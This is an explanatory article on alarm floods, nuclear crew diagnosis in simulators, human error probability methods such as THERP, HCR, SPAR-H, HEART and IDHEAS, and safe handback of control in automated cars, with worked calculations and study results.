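*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short summary by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, lists other problems besides the excessive alarms. The control system wrongly showed the stuck valve as open, much like the light at Three Mile Island. The screens gave no overview of the process, nobody had assessed the consequences of a modification, and staff tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

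The alarm flood was probably not the main reason the operators failed to diagnose the problem. They had hours before the flood to notice that liquid was entering the vessel and not leaving it, and a screen comparing the two flows might have made this clear. The flood mattered more at the end, when seeing one alarm about the flare drum could still have prompted a shutdown.

According to Human Factors 101's *Alarm management*, a later report for HSE concluded that the problems at Texaco were widespread in industry. HSE also advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator responding to a control-system alarm.

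### How many alarms are too many?

An alarm flood is a period when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. The usual threshold comes from ISA-18.2, an American standard. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021) lists it as more than ten alarms in ten minutes for one operator, with the flood ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The targets in ISA-18.2 are an average of about one alarm every ten minutes and floods less than 1% of the time.

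The other main reference is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems* (2024), the fourth edition of a guide from an association of industrial companies. Under EEMUA's earlier guidelines, an operator can manage fewer than ten alarms in the first ten minutes after an upset but will struggle with more than 20. At Milford Haven, alarms came at a rate of about 250 in ten minutes.

Real plants often have far more alarms than this. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares the EEMUA recommendations with figures from Matrikon, a company that sold alarm-management software:

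| | Recommended | Oil and gas | Petrochemicals | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per ten minutes | 1 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| Peak alarms per ten minutes | 10 | 220 | 180 | 350 |
| Share of alarms with high priority | 5% | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Plants that ask such a company for help probably have worse alarm problems than most. An industry consortium's study of 37 operator consoles found a lower average of 2.3 alarms per ten minutes in normal operation, according to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*. But even if a typical plant's peaks are several times lower than those in the table, they are still floods.

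Operators who face frequent alarms learn to ignore them. The Energy Institute describes the gas plant at Longford, Australia, where explosions killed two people in 1998. Operators there normally saw 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident. They routinely ignored alarms and had little choice at that rate.

Researchers at Louisiana State University measured how performance falls as alarms become more frequent. In the first of two experiments, students ran a simulated oil pipeline in ten-minute sessions with one, two, five, ten or 20 alarms. They responded equally quickly at every rate up to ten, but significantly more slowly at 20. Uhack (2010) reports in *Empirically evaluating and developing alarm rate standards* that the 39 participants' performance dropped severely between ten and 20 alarms.

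The second experiment tested 25 professional pipeline and refinery operators for an hour at each alarm rate. *Performance of control room operators in alarm management* (Buddaraju, 2011) found a significant difference in response time between 25 and 30 alarms per ten minutes. According to Chemical Processing, the operators averaged 19 seconds per alarm at the lowest rate, 15 alarms per ten minutes, and almost 26 seconds at 30.

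Those figures explain why a queue began to form at the highest rate. If $n$ alarms arrive in ten minutes and each takes $s$ seconds to deal with, the share of the operator's time that they need is

$$\rho = \frac{n s}{600}$$

Fifteen alarms in ten minutes, at 19 seconds each, take up about half of an operator's time. Thirty alarms in ten minutes, at 26 seconds each, would take 13 minutes to handle, so about 23% of them have to wait. The operators mostly let the low-priority alarms wait. At Milford Haven, two people working at 26 seconds an alarm could have dealt with about 51 of the 275 alarms.

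The estimate is only a rough guide to a real emergency. Operators can dismiss some alarms at a glance, so it is too pessimistic. But the volunteers in the simulator had no phone calls to answer or repairs to organise, so the rates they managed are close to an upper limit. This is a good reason to keep the official threshold at ten, even though professionals in the experiment coped with more than twice that.

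The experiments also show that calm conditions hide differences in skill. Professionals and students performed about equally at 10 alarms in 10 minutes, but at 20 the professionals were about twice as fast. A manager who watches only normal shifts could therefore overrate a new operator.

It is less clear that removing alarms helps. In *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff*, Stanton, Harrison and colleagues asked 45 people to pick out target messages from a scrolling list while comparing rotated shapes. Participants detected targets less well when messages arrived every second than when they arrived every four or eight seconds. The proportion of irrelevant messages made no significant difference, but each combination of speed and proportion had only five participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

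Stanton and colleagues also describe a study of an advanced alarm display that removed 80% of the alarms. Operators who used it took more control actions and needed longer to bring the plant under control. Some of the "redundant" alarms had apparently been helping them follow events.

Most of these experiments measured how well people notice alarms or how quickly they respond, not whether they work out what has gone wrong. An operator could acknowledge every alarm promptly and still misdiagnose the fault. A single cause can set off a long chain of alarms, and ProcessOnline's *Alarming discoveries* notes that the first alarm in the list may not be the closest to the cause.

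### How licensed nuclear crews perform

Tests of diagnosis come mostly from nuclear simulators. In late 2006, 14 crews of three licensed operators each faced simulated accidents at a research laboratory in Halden, Norway. In one accident, a tube in a steam generator breaks, and radioactive water from the reactor leaks into the steam system. The crew has to work out which generator is leaking and close it off. In the simple version, crews had 20 minutes to do this, and 13 of the 14 succeeded. The fastest crew took about ten minutes and the slowest about 21.

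In the harder version, a steam pipe broke at the same moment and the radiation readings that normally reveal a broken tube were missing. Seven of the 14 crews missed the 25-minute limit, and times ranged from about 20 to 45 minutes. All the crews were licensed and used similar emergency procedures.

Later in the harder version, the crews opened a relief valve to lower the pressure and then tried to close it, but it stayed partly open, as at Three Mile Island. All seven crews whose position indicator showed "open" ordered the backup valve closed within the five-minute limit. The indicator falsely showed "closed" for the other seven crews, and all of them missed the limit. Changing the indicator mattered more than any difference between the crews. If the indicator had no effect, a split this complete would happen by chance about once in 3,400 experiments.

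*Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* (2016) reports that a number of crews who missed one of the strict limits still completed the task and brought the accident under control. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, the field that estimates the probability of human error, and the failure counts serve mainly to check its methods.

Older simulator exercises gave very different results. Massaiu (2014), in *Extracting Human Reliability Information from Data Collected at Different Simulators*, cites studies from the late 1980s that recorded no significant deviations in 1,600 opportunities. Taken alone, this suggests a failure rate below about 0.2%. But the Halden crews also did well on the version that resembled their training, and half of them were late when two failures overlapped. The 747 pilots in Casner's experiment showed the same pattern.

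Some of the differences between crews came from their first few actions. For example, a crew that shuts down the reactor early sees different readings, and reaches the relevant procedure at a different time, than one that waits. Other differences came from how crew members divided tasks and shared information. Interviews do not seem to predict which crews will be fast. A team led by Huang visited a reactor outside the United States in 1990 and found that crews' times for key actions did not correlate well with interview ratings of team quality.

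### Designing for no operator action

Nuclear designers partly avoid the problem by assuming, when they analyse an accident, that operators will do nothing for a set period, so the automatic systems must keep the plant safe alone during that time. The period is commonly ten minutes in older American practice and about 30 minutes in British and German practice. The American standard ANSI/ANS-58.8 sets minimum times that depend on the type of accident, and adds time for each control that the operators have to move. Some newer reactors, such as Westinghouse's AP1000, can cool the core for 72 hours without any operator action.

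The Halden results suggest that ten minutes would be tight for some tasks. In the simple tube rupture, the fastest crew took about ten minutes and all crews finished within 30. In the harder version, the slowest took more than 30 minutes. However, the convention only sets the earliest time at which designers may count on operators to act, and designers must also show that operators then have enough time to finish the job.

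The convention protects a plant from slow operators, but it doesn't stop operators from acting early and wrongly. At Three Mile Island, the automatic cooling would easily have satisfied a ten-minute rule if an operator had not cut it back after four and a half minutes.

This approach rarely works for cars and aircraft, because they cannot stop and wait while a person works out the problem. A reactor can wait because the trip stops most of the heat production at once, and pumps and tanks can deal with the remaining heat. The crew of Air France 447 could have left the controls alone for a while, but no display indicated this.

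### Computerised procedures and alarm aids

After Three Mile Island, nuclear plants rewrote their emergency procedures so that crews could respond to symptoms, such as falling pressure, without first identifying the accident. Computers can now display these procedures. The simplest systems show only the text, while more advanced ones also fill in live readings and check whether the condition for each step is met. Some carry out a series of steps once the operator approves it.

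Alarm software can also hide the alarms that always follow a trip, so that the unexpected ones stand out. *Alarm Management* (2022), a technical bulletin from the US National Institutes of Health, describes this approach. Other programs compare the first alarms in a flood with records of past floods and suggest a likely cause, and researchers increasingly use machine learning for the comparison. Such comparisons should help most with faults the plant has had before, but the crew at Three Mile Island described their accident as a combination of events they had never met in operation or training.

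Laberge, Bullemer and colleagues (2014) write in *Addressing alarm flood situations in the process industries* that alarm floods remain a significant problem despite efforts to improve alarm systems, and that the usual summary displays do not fully support operators during an upset.

Another accident in the Halden experiment shows a risk of relying on software that reads the same instruments as the crew. The steam generators lost their water supply, and the procedure required crews to start alternative cooling once the level in two of the three generators fell below 12%. In the harder version, two gauges stuck slightly above 12% while the generators ran dry, so a program that followed the procedure literally would never have started the cooling. All ten crews in the results realised that the gauges were wrong or found another reason to act, and started the cooling no later than 25 minutes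 after the generators were empty. Ten successes are still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 26%.

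## How is the probability of human error under time pressure estimated?

Analysts compare the time people need with the time they have, get a probability from a curve or formula, and adjust it for conditions such as stress or misleading displays. The estimate depends heavily on the method. For a reactor crew with ten minutes to respond to an alarm, the common methods give error probabilities from about 1 in 400 to 1 in 2.

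Human reliability analysis mainly produces human error probabilities, which are estimates of the chance that a person fails at a defined task under stated conditions. The field began in the 1950s at Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, where researchers studied errors in handling aircraft weapons. Risk analysts combine human error probabilities with the failure rates of pumps and valves to estimate how often a plant will have an accident.

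### Defining the task and the deadline

*Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Kelly and Boring, 2009), divides the work into identifying possible errors, modelling how they lead to an accident, and estimating their probabilities.

The task has to be specific enough that an observer could tell whether the crew had failed, such as "starts the backup pump within ten minutes of the low-flow alarm" rather than "deals with the loss of cooling water". Engineers set the ten-minute limit by calculating how long the plant can go without the pump. Analysts use training records, walkthroughs and interviews with operators to estimate how long the crew needs.

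A crew can fail by responding correctly but too late, or by misunderstanding the situation or doing the wrong thing however much time it has. If $P_t$ is the chance of running out of time and $P_c$ is the chance of the other kind of failure, the total is

$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t)$$

Only the newest methods calculate these two parts separately. Older ones usually read a single probability of failed diagnosis from the time available.

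The backup pump is the example for all the methods below. The crew has ten minutes to respond, and half of the crews in simulator sessions respond within four.

### THERP

THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction, is the oldest of the methods still in common use. Alan Swain and colleagues at Sandia developed it for the NRC and published the final handbook in 1983. Two of its curves give the probability that a control-room crew has not diagnosed an abnormal event a given time after the alarm. Analysts use the screening curve, which is deliberately pessimistic, to find the tasks that need closer analysis, and then use the nominal curve for those tasks.

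| Time after the alarm | Screening curve | Nominal curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 10 minutes | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 minutes | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 1 hour | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 1 day | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |

For the backup pump, the nominal curve gives an error probability of 0.1 at ten minutes. If pressing the buttons takes two minutes, the crew has only eight minutes to think, so the analyst should read the curve at eight minutes, where the probability is slightly higher. The handbook gives the ten-minute value an uncertainty factor of ten in each direction, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

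The analyst then adds the probability of a slip in carrying out the response. The probability of operating the wrong control in a well-arranged group is about 0.001, which the analyst multiplies by up to ten for stress and inexperience. With ten minutes available, such slips add little to the 0.1 probability of a failed diagnosis.

Finally, the analyst considers whether a colleague would catch the error. Two people in the same room with the same displays tend to make the same mistake, so THERP has five levels of dependence between them. Suppose a colleague working alone would miss a problem 5% of the time. If the first operator has already missed it, the colleague's chance of missing it too rises to about 19% at moderate dependence and 53% at high dependence.

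The diagnosis curve does not use the crew's median time of four minutes. It gives the same error probability, 0.1, to a crew that usually needs two minutes and to one that usually needs nine.

### HCR

The Human Cognitive Reliability model, or HCR, dates from 1984 and uses the ratio between the two times. If $t$ is the time available and $T_{50}$ is the median response time, the chance that a crew has not responded by time $t$ is

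$$P = \exp\left[-\left(\frac{t/T_{50} - B}{A}\right)^{C}\right]$$

The constants $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the kind of thinking the task demands. Skill-based tasks are almost automatic, rule-based tasks follow a known procedure, and knowledge-based tasks require people to work out an answer.

Starting the backup pump is a rule-based task, for which $A$ is 0.601, $B$ is 0.6 and $C$ is 0.9. The calculation goes as follows:

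1. Divide ten minutes by four, which gives 2.5.
2. Subtract 0.6 and divide by 0.601, which gives 3.16.
3. Raise this to the power 0.9, which gives 2.82.
4. Take the exponential of −2.82, which gives 0.06.

About one crew in 17 would be too late. With the same numbers, the probability of being too late is 0.003 using the skill-based constants and 0.12 using the knowledge-based ones. If an analyst is unsure which kind of task it is, the estimate can therefore be uncertain by a factor of nearly 50.

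The analyst can also increase the median to account for bad conditions. For a grave emergency, the model adds 44%, which raises the median to 5.76 minutes and the failure probability from 0.06 to 0.17.

Late in the 1980s, the American electricity industry's research institute timed crews at plant simulators to test the model, and the results did not support the three curves. Its later version, HCR/ORE, uses a lognormal curve, the same shape that the section on drivers used for takeover times:

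$$P = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln(t/T_{50})}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here $\sigma$ measures how much the crews differ. For the backup pump, a $\sigma$ of 0.4 gives a probability of 0.011, while 0.7 gives 0.095, so an analyst needs to know $\sigma$ as well as the median response.

### SPAR-H

Staff at the Idaho National Laboratory developed SPAR-H for the NRC as a quicker alternative to THERP. The analyst starts with an error probability of 0.01 if the task is mainly diagnosis or 0.001 if it is mainly action, then multiplies it by a number for each of eight influences, including available time, stress, procedures and display design.

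These are the levels for time in a diagnosis task:

| Level | Time available | Multiplier | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | Too short to diagnose the problem | none | 1.0 |
| Barely adequate | About two thirds of the average time needed | 10 | 0.1 |
| Nominal | Enough on average | 1 | 0.01 |
| Extra | One to two times the time needed, and over 30 minutes | 0.1 | 0.001 |
| Expansive | More than twice the time needed, and over 30 minutes | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

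Read literally, SPAR-H's definitions give an error probability of 0.01 for starting the pump within ten minutes. Ten minutes is two and a half times the median response time, so the time is at least nominal, and because it is under 30 minutes it cannot count as extra. If the analyst judges the time to be barely adequate, SPAR-H gives 0.1, the same as THERP, but the definitions don't support that judgment.

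SPAR-H's definition of "barely adequate" time is also strange. Two thirds of four minutes is 2 minutes 40 seconds, when more than half of the crews would still be working on the problem. SPAR-H gives a failure probability of 0.1 in this case, while HCR gives 0.87.

Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, trace the time multipliers to a THERP table that contains the screening curve's values. They matched "barely adequate" to 20 minutes and "nominal" to 30, and left out the ten-minute value of 0.5. Laumann and Rasmussen (2014), in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors*, found no argument for leaving it out. They propose a multiplier of 50 when there is barely enough time, which would make the probability of error 0.5, and consider the multiplier of 0.01 for expansive time very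 optimistic.

Multiplying several influences can push the result above 1. Barely adequate time (10), high stress (2) and misleading displays (50) multiply to 1,000, and 1,000 times 0.01 is 10, which isn't a probability. SPAR-H has a correction for cases with three or more bad conditions. If $N$ is the starting probability and $M$ is the product of the multipliers, the corrected value is

$$P = \frac{N M}{N(M - 1) + 1}$$

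which here gives 0.91.

### HEART

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, came from the British ergonomist Jeremy Williams in the mid-1980s. It has no clock. The analyst picks the closest of a short list of generic tasks, each with a probability of error under good conditions:

| Generic task | Probability |
|---|---|
| Totally unfamiliar, done at speed with no real idea of the consequences | 0.55 |
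| Complex, needing a high level of understanding and skill | 0.16 |
| Fairly simple, done rapidly or with scant attention | 0.09 |
| Routine, highly practised and rapid | 0.02 |
| Changing the state of a system by following procedures, with some checking | 0.003 |

The analyst then lists the conditions that make errors more likely. Each has a maximum multiplier, which is 17 for an unfamiliar situation and 11 for a shortage of time to detect and correct errors. Because conditions are rarely at their worst, the analyst also judges what proportion $a$ of the full effect applies, from 0 to 1. A condition with maximum multiplier $E$ then multiplies the probability by

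$$(E - 1)a + 1$$

If starting the pump counts as a routine task and time shortage has 40% of its full effect, the multiplier is 5 and the probability of error is 0.1. At full effect, the probability would be 0.22. The analyst can't check from the calculation whether 40% is right.

### The same event in different hands

| Method and choice | Probability that the pump starts too late or not at all |
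|---|---|
| THERP, nominal curve | 0.1 |
| THERP, screening curve | 0.5 |
| HCR, rule-based | 0.06 |
| HCR, skill-based | 0.003 |
| HCR, knowledge-based | 0.12 |
| SPAR-H, time barely adequate | 0.1 |
| SPAR-H, time nominal | 0.01 |
| HEART, routine task, time shortage at 40% | 0.1 |

Most of the spread in this table comes from choices made within a method. For the same crew and plant, HCR's estimates vary by a factor of nearly 50 and SPAR-H's by a factor of ten. An analyst could choose similar values from three methods, such as 0.1, 0.06 and 0.1, but this would be weak evidence that the methods agree, because SPAR-H takes its numbers from THERP and the methods measure slightly different things.

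### IDHEAS

The NRC's newer IDHEAS methods calculate the probabilities of the two kinds of failure separately. *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)* is the version for judging real events and equipment faults. The analyst breaks the response into critical tasks and identifies how each could fail in noticing, understanding, deciding, acting or coordinating between teams. Each possible failure has a base probability, which the analyst adjusts for the conditions. The adjusted probabilities together give $P_c$.

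For $P_t$, the analyst uses two distributions instead of two numbers. One covers the time that different crews need, and the other covers how long the plant really allows, which may vary with the size of a leak or the amount of water in a tank. If both follow the ordinary bell curve, with means $\mu_n$ (needed) and $\mu_a$ (available) and standard deviations $\sigma_n$ and $\sigma_a$, then

$$P_t = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_n}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_n^2}}\right)$$

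If crews need four minutes on average, with a standard deviation of two, and always have exactly ten, then $P_t$, the probability that they run out of time, is about 0.0013. If the time available also varies, with a mean of ten minutes and a standard deviation of two, $P_t$ rises to 0.017, about 13 times as high. For this reason, *Estimating the Contributions to Human Error Probability* (2024) argues against the usual practice of using single values, which can hide the risk from differences between crews and plant conditions.

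The shape of the curve also matters, as it does for drivers' takeover times. With the available time fixed at ten minutes and the same mean and standard deviation, a lognormal curve gives an error probability of 0.015 instead of 0.0013.

Hunter, Pan and colleagues report that the NRC is considering replacing SPAR-H with IDHEAS-ECA for assessing events. They add that many of the human error probabilities in the NRC's existing plant models are industry averages, which cannot reflect how a particular plant trains its crews.

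### Where the numbers come from

Most of the estimates come from old data and expert judgement. *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980), the draft version of THERP, lists its sources as nuclear plants and their simulators, process industries, industrial and military data, field studies, artificial laboratory tasks and expert opinion. Kelly and Boring mention bomb-building among the sources.

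The estimates for simple actions are based on the most data, because people turn switches and read meters often enough for researchers to count the mistakes. The diagnosis curves are based on much less. The consultancy Jensen Hughes still recommends THERP for many actions, but it calls the method's time curve "wildly speculative" and says this is recognised in the handbook.

Data on extreme stress are scarce too, because researchers cannot ethically put people in fear of their lives. THERP gives a failure probability of 0.25 for diagnosis under extreme stress. The draft handbook draws on studies from the 1950s and early 1960s, including one set in which researchers led soldiers to believe they were in real danger. SPAR-H multiplies its starting value by five to get 0.05. Boring and Blackman describe the lower figure as a balance between crediting the operator and acknowledging the risk.

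They also write that the team used expert judgement wherever it could not derive a value from THERP or another method. For example, the multipliers that lower the error probability under good conditions are not directly based on data. Kelly and Boring warn that experts on a plant may be poor at estimating probabilities, that one person can dominate a group, and that people who agree about a task may still give different numbers for it.

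The NRC has since collected human error data in 27 tables, two of which help analysts estimate how much the time needed for a task varies. IDHEAS therefore draws on a broader base of data than the older methods did. Experts still fill many of the gaps in the data. When the NRC had Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examine how to estimate the time needed and available for a task, the laboratory gathered its evidence by questioning experts.

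### How predictions compared with real crews

Two projects compared the methods' predictions with how licensed crews performed in simulators. The International HRA Empirical Study used the 14 crews at Halden whose tube-rupture results appear in the section on plant operators. Thirteen teams of analysts, using a range of methods, received descriptions of the scenarios and predicted how likely crews were to fail each task and why, without seeing the crews' results.

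The teams were moderately good at telling the hard tasks from the easy ones. But their error probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten and sometimes by more than a hundred, and several teams expected far too few failures on the hardest tasks.

That study couldn't show whether the methods or the analysts caused the disagreement, because few teams shared a method. The US HRA Empirical Study therefore assigned each method to at least two teams and compared their predictions with the performance of four crews in an American plant's simulator. Teams using the same method still reached clearly different probabilities, partly because they had interpreted the crew's task differently before looking up any values. *A Model-Based Human Reliability Analysis Methodology (PHOENIX Method)* (Ekanem, 2013) attributes part of the variation to methods that don't explicitly describe what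 causes errors and don't record enough of the analyst's reasoning. One of the NRC's goals for IDHEAS was to reduce such differences.

A rough comparison with the Halden results shows that a time curve leaves out the effect of missing information. At the 20 minutes allowed for the simple tube rupture, THERP's nominal curve gives 1% and its screening curve gives 10%. One crew in 14 was late, which is compatible with either. At the 25 minutes allowed for the harder version, the curves give roughly 0.3% and 3%, but half the crews were late because they lacked the usual radiation readings.

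SPAR-H can match the harder result if the analyst rates the displays as missing or misleading. The multiplier is then 50 and the probability of error is 0.5, the same as the share of crews who were late. If the analyst rates the displays as poor, the multiplier is 10 and the probability is only 0.1. An analyst who has already seen the result can easily choose the rating that fits it.

Simulator studies cannot be used to check the small failure probabilities that matter most in a risk assessment, because showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 attempts without a failure.

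### Are the numbers worth having?

Critics complain that the estimates are too uncertain to use in decisions. Analysts disagree with one another, and the arithmetic is also doubtful. SPAR-H multiplies the effects of time and stress as if they were separate, but a crew that is short of time is usually stressed by it. Laumann and Rasmussen report that analysts' ratings of the two had a correlation of 0.67 for diagnosis tasks. An analyst who multiplies by ten for time and by five for stress may be counting the same problem twice. Boring and Blackman acknowledge that the effects may not multiply this way.

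Other critics object to giving people an error rate, as one might give a valve a failure rate. Kelly and Boring teach a version of this argument from the safety researcher Sidney Dekker, who treats error as a symptom of problems in people's tools, tasks and surroundings. For example, whether the Halden crews responded to the stuck valve in time depended entirely on their position indicator, so an average failure rate of 50% does not describe any of them.

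Defenders can reply that a human error probability describes a task under stated conditions, not a person, and that the larger multipliers apply to bad displays and missing procedures. ATHEANA, which the NRC developed in the 1990s, goes further. It assumes that trained crews rarely fail at random, so analysts look for the combinations of plant conditions and weak procedures that would mislead a good crew. In principle this answers much of Dekker's objection, but an analyst still has to think of the misleading indicator beforehand.

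Time curves also leave out the chance that a crew responds quickly but wrongly, because they estimate only the chance that it has not responded by a deadline. They would not count the error at Three Mile Island, for example, where an operator cut back the emergency cooling.

The strongest defence of these estimates is that they are only needed to rank risks. Swain and Guttmann wrote that their probabilities should be adequate for judging the relative merits of different equipment, procedures and practices, and for rough comparisons between plants. Suppose a design change gives the crew 20 minutes to start the pump instead of ten. The error probability on THERP's nominal curve then falls from 0.1 to 0.01. Even if both figures are five times too low, the change is still worth making, because the same error in both does not change their order.

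Ranking tasks by their estimated error probability works best when the tasks are similar. It fails when an error in the estimates affects only one side of the comparison, for example when an engineer weighs more operator training against a more reliable pump. The pump's failure rate may come from thousands of recorded starts, while the crew's error rate comes from a judgement about whether ten minutes is "barely adequate". Ranking also fails if nobody has thought of the condition that makes a task hard, because the task will then be ranked near the bottom.

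Analysts can avoid false precision by setting a minimum for their probability estimates. As Kelly and Boring summarise it, the NRC's good-practice guidance recommends that first-pass estimates for actions after an accident begins go no lower than 0.1 for a single action and 0.05 for any combination of actions in one sequence. Without a minimum, multiplying three failure probabilities of 0.01 gives one in a million, even though the same confused crew might well make all three mistakes.

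### Below one minute

The time curves in THERP and SPAR-H are not useful for predicting responses within a minute, because both set the probability of failure in that time to 1. The 1975 *Reactor Safety Study*, an ancestor of THERP, likewise assumed that an operator would almost certainly fail to act correctly in the first 60 seconds after a large loss of coolant. These are cautious assumptions about diagnosing a fault in a large plant. Applied to a car, they would imply that every driver fails to take over within seven seconds, but most intervene in two or three. All 20 airline pilots in the surprise stall experiment also began to recover within seconds.

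HCR seems to avoid the problem because it uses only the ratio of two times, which could be in seconds or minutes. The invented group of drivers in the section on takeover times had a median of about 2.7 seconds and a time budget of seven. For that group, HCR gives a failure probability of 0.2% with the skill-based constants and 5% with the rule-based ones. The lognormal curve gave 2.1%, which lies between the two, but the formula doesn't show which constants suit a driver looking up from a phone. HCR also assumes that nobody responds in less than 60 or 70% of the median time, depending on the constants, although more than a fifth of drivers in the lognormal group are faster than 70% of the median.

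The time calculation in IDHEAS-ECA has no lower limit, and an NRC report applies it to a confined-space scenario in which people have 60 seconds. Its accuracy depends on the estimate of how long people take, and a ten-second error that would hardly matter in a half-hour task could greatly change the result in a 60-second one. Yang, Boring and Park (2025), in *Time Distribution Analysis for Task Primitives to Support Dynamic Human Reliability Analysis*, study how long operators take over the basic steps that make up a task. This might eventually let analysts estimate how long a short response takes by combining the measured times of its steps.

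For now, the best evidence on responses within seconds comes from timing people in the task itself, as the driving and flight experiments do. But $P_t$ covers only the people who respond too late. Drivers who take over in time but swerve into the next lane count toward $P_c$, and none of these methods has a base probability derived from drivers.

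## What makes a handback safer?

A handback is safest when the machine can reach a safe state by itself if nobody takes over. Better alerts, more time, driver monitoring and training also help, but each improves only some steps in a takeover. Most make people respond sooner, but few help them understand what they are taking over.

### Better alerts

Drivers respond faster to alerts they can hear or feel than to lights, by well over a second in the meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues. *Automated vehicle's human-machine interfaces design with haptic feedback* (2026), which pools 19 studies of vibrating alerts, found that vibration generally works better than a visual signal, particularly when the driver's eyes are busy with something else. Combining vibration with other signals can work better still. Drivers often respond faster to vibration in the hands than in the seat, although a driver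 holding a phone won't feel the steering wheel shake.

An alert can also indicate what the driver has to do. Berger, Damm and colleagues (2026), in *The role of take-over cue informativity in interrupted take-over requests*, had 45 people watch videos of a car driving itself. A cue then indicated that they would have to change lane, that they would have to change speed, or only that they would have to do one or the other. They pressed the right button after 585 milliseconds on average with a specific cue, compared with 628 with the vague one. A car at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 1.2 metres in those 43 milliseconds. The error rate was about 1% with both kinds of cue.

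In half the trials, participants first had to decide whether a string of letters was a real word. This simulated a phone ringing just as the driver looks up. The specific cue still helped after this interruption, though by 37 milliseconds instead of 50. The benefit also shrank with practice.

These gains are tiny, but the task was simple. Participants pressed buttons in a laboratory and never had to work out why the car needed them. Berger and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers who got more information about the hazard had better situation awareness, judging by their eye movements. Naming the problem probably helps most when the machine has identified the cause and the person can't see it. On Air France 447, the computers had detected the symptoms of blocked probes, but the pilots got no message about it.

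No alert helps with a silent failure, because the machine doesn't know that it has failed.

### More time, if people use it

Designers can give people longer to take over, and they can fit the time to the person. *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* proposes predicting how long a driver will need and then adding a buffer, the time left over once the driver has control:

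$$\text{time budget} = \text{predicted takeover time} + \text{buffer}$$

To find the right buffer, the researchers gave 57 drivers in the Delft simulator seven seconds to take over and get past a crash. Drivers who had five or six seconds left after taking over braked more gently, felt less at risk and were more satisfied than those with less time left. Most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. The researchers suggest a buffer of 6.35 seconds for drivers who should take over within three seconds, and 5.30 seconds for slower ones.

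The experiment is weak evidence for this rule. Everyone had the same seven seconds, so the drivers with six seconds left were those who took over in one second. They may have been more alert or more skilled, and that alone could explain why they drove better. The rule matched drivers' preferences 13% more closely than a fixed seven seconds did, but the researchers had derived it from the same drivers' preferences, and nobody drove with it. Oddly, the rule also gives 9.25 seconds in total to a driver with a predicted takeover time of 2.9 seconds, but only 8.4 to a slower driver with a predicted time of 3.1 seconds.

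Still, the general idea is sensible, because a tired driver needs longer to take over than an alert one. The same paper cites an experiment in which fatigued drivers given five seconds to take over braked harder, chose worse paths and crashed more often than alert drivers.

However, extra time helps only if the driver spends it looking at the road and mirrors. A driver who hears a chime and knows there is time to spare may finish the sentence they are reading. In one experiment on two-stage warnings, drivers preferred seven seconds between the stages, and with nine they paid more attention to their other task. Extra time therefore works best with something that ends the distraction, such as switching off the film on the car's screen. The car must also detect the problem early, and the Delft researchers accept that their rule can't help when another car suddenly cuts in.

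### Watching the driver

A car can check whether its driver is paying attention. AAA's *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022) divides these systems into direct ones, which point a camera at the driver, and indirect ones, which mostly use the steering wheel to detect whether the driver is there.

Monitoring drivers' attention indirectly, such as through the steering wheel, seems to teach them to do what stops the warnings. According to Fast Company Middle East, 14 people drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot and set off 3,858 attention warnings, about one every three miles. They responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, reports that many of them soon learned the timing of the reminders. IIHS's president,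 David Harkey, said that people trained to think that paying attention means nudging the wheel every few seconds will do exactly that.

Drivers of a Volvo with similar technology were much more likely to check their phones or eat while using it than when driving unassisted. In another IIHS study, *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, drivers were more than twice as likely to seem disengaged after a month with Volvo's system as they were at the start.

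The warnings may still help. Every Tesla driver in the study had them, so we can't tell how much longer the same people would have looked away without them. But the three seconds drivers took to touch the wheel shows only how quickly they complied with the warning, and a driver can touch the wheel without looking up.

Cameras are harder to fool, but the two fatal Ford crashes show that it is possible. Requiring longer glances at the road would fix the weakness in one of those cars, but would not catch a driver holding a phone above the steering wheel, as the other driver apparently did. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* covers whether owners accept a camera system, which matters because drivers may switch off one that annoys them. It does not show whether they watch the road more.

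Companies that employ drivers can also have people check on them, though family cars have no equivalent. Uber went back to two-person crews after the Tempe crash.

### Keeping the person involved

Shared control lets the driver steer a little without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports on a survey of 1,260 owners of Level 2 cars. Those whose cars allowed shared control were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would stay hands-free in road situations that would worry most people. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that drivers hesitate to intervene if they have to reactivate the system each time.

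The survey recorded what people said they would do, and people who choose different cars may differ in other ways. Ford's BlueCruise also allows shared control, but neither Ford driver in the fatal crashes steered. Making it easy to steer helps only once the driver has noticed a reason to.

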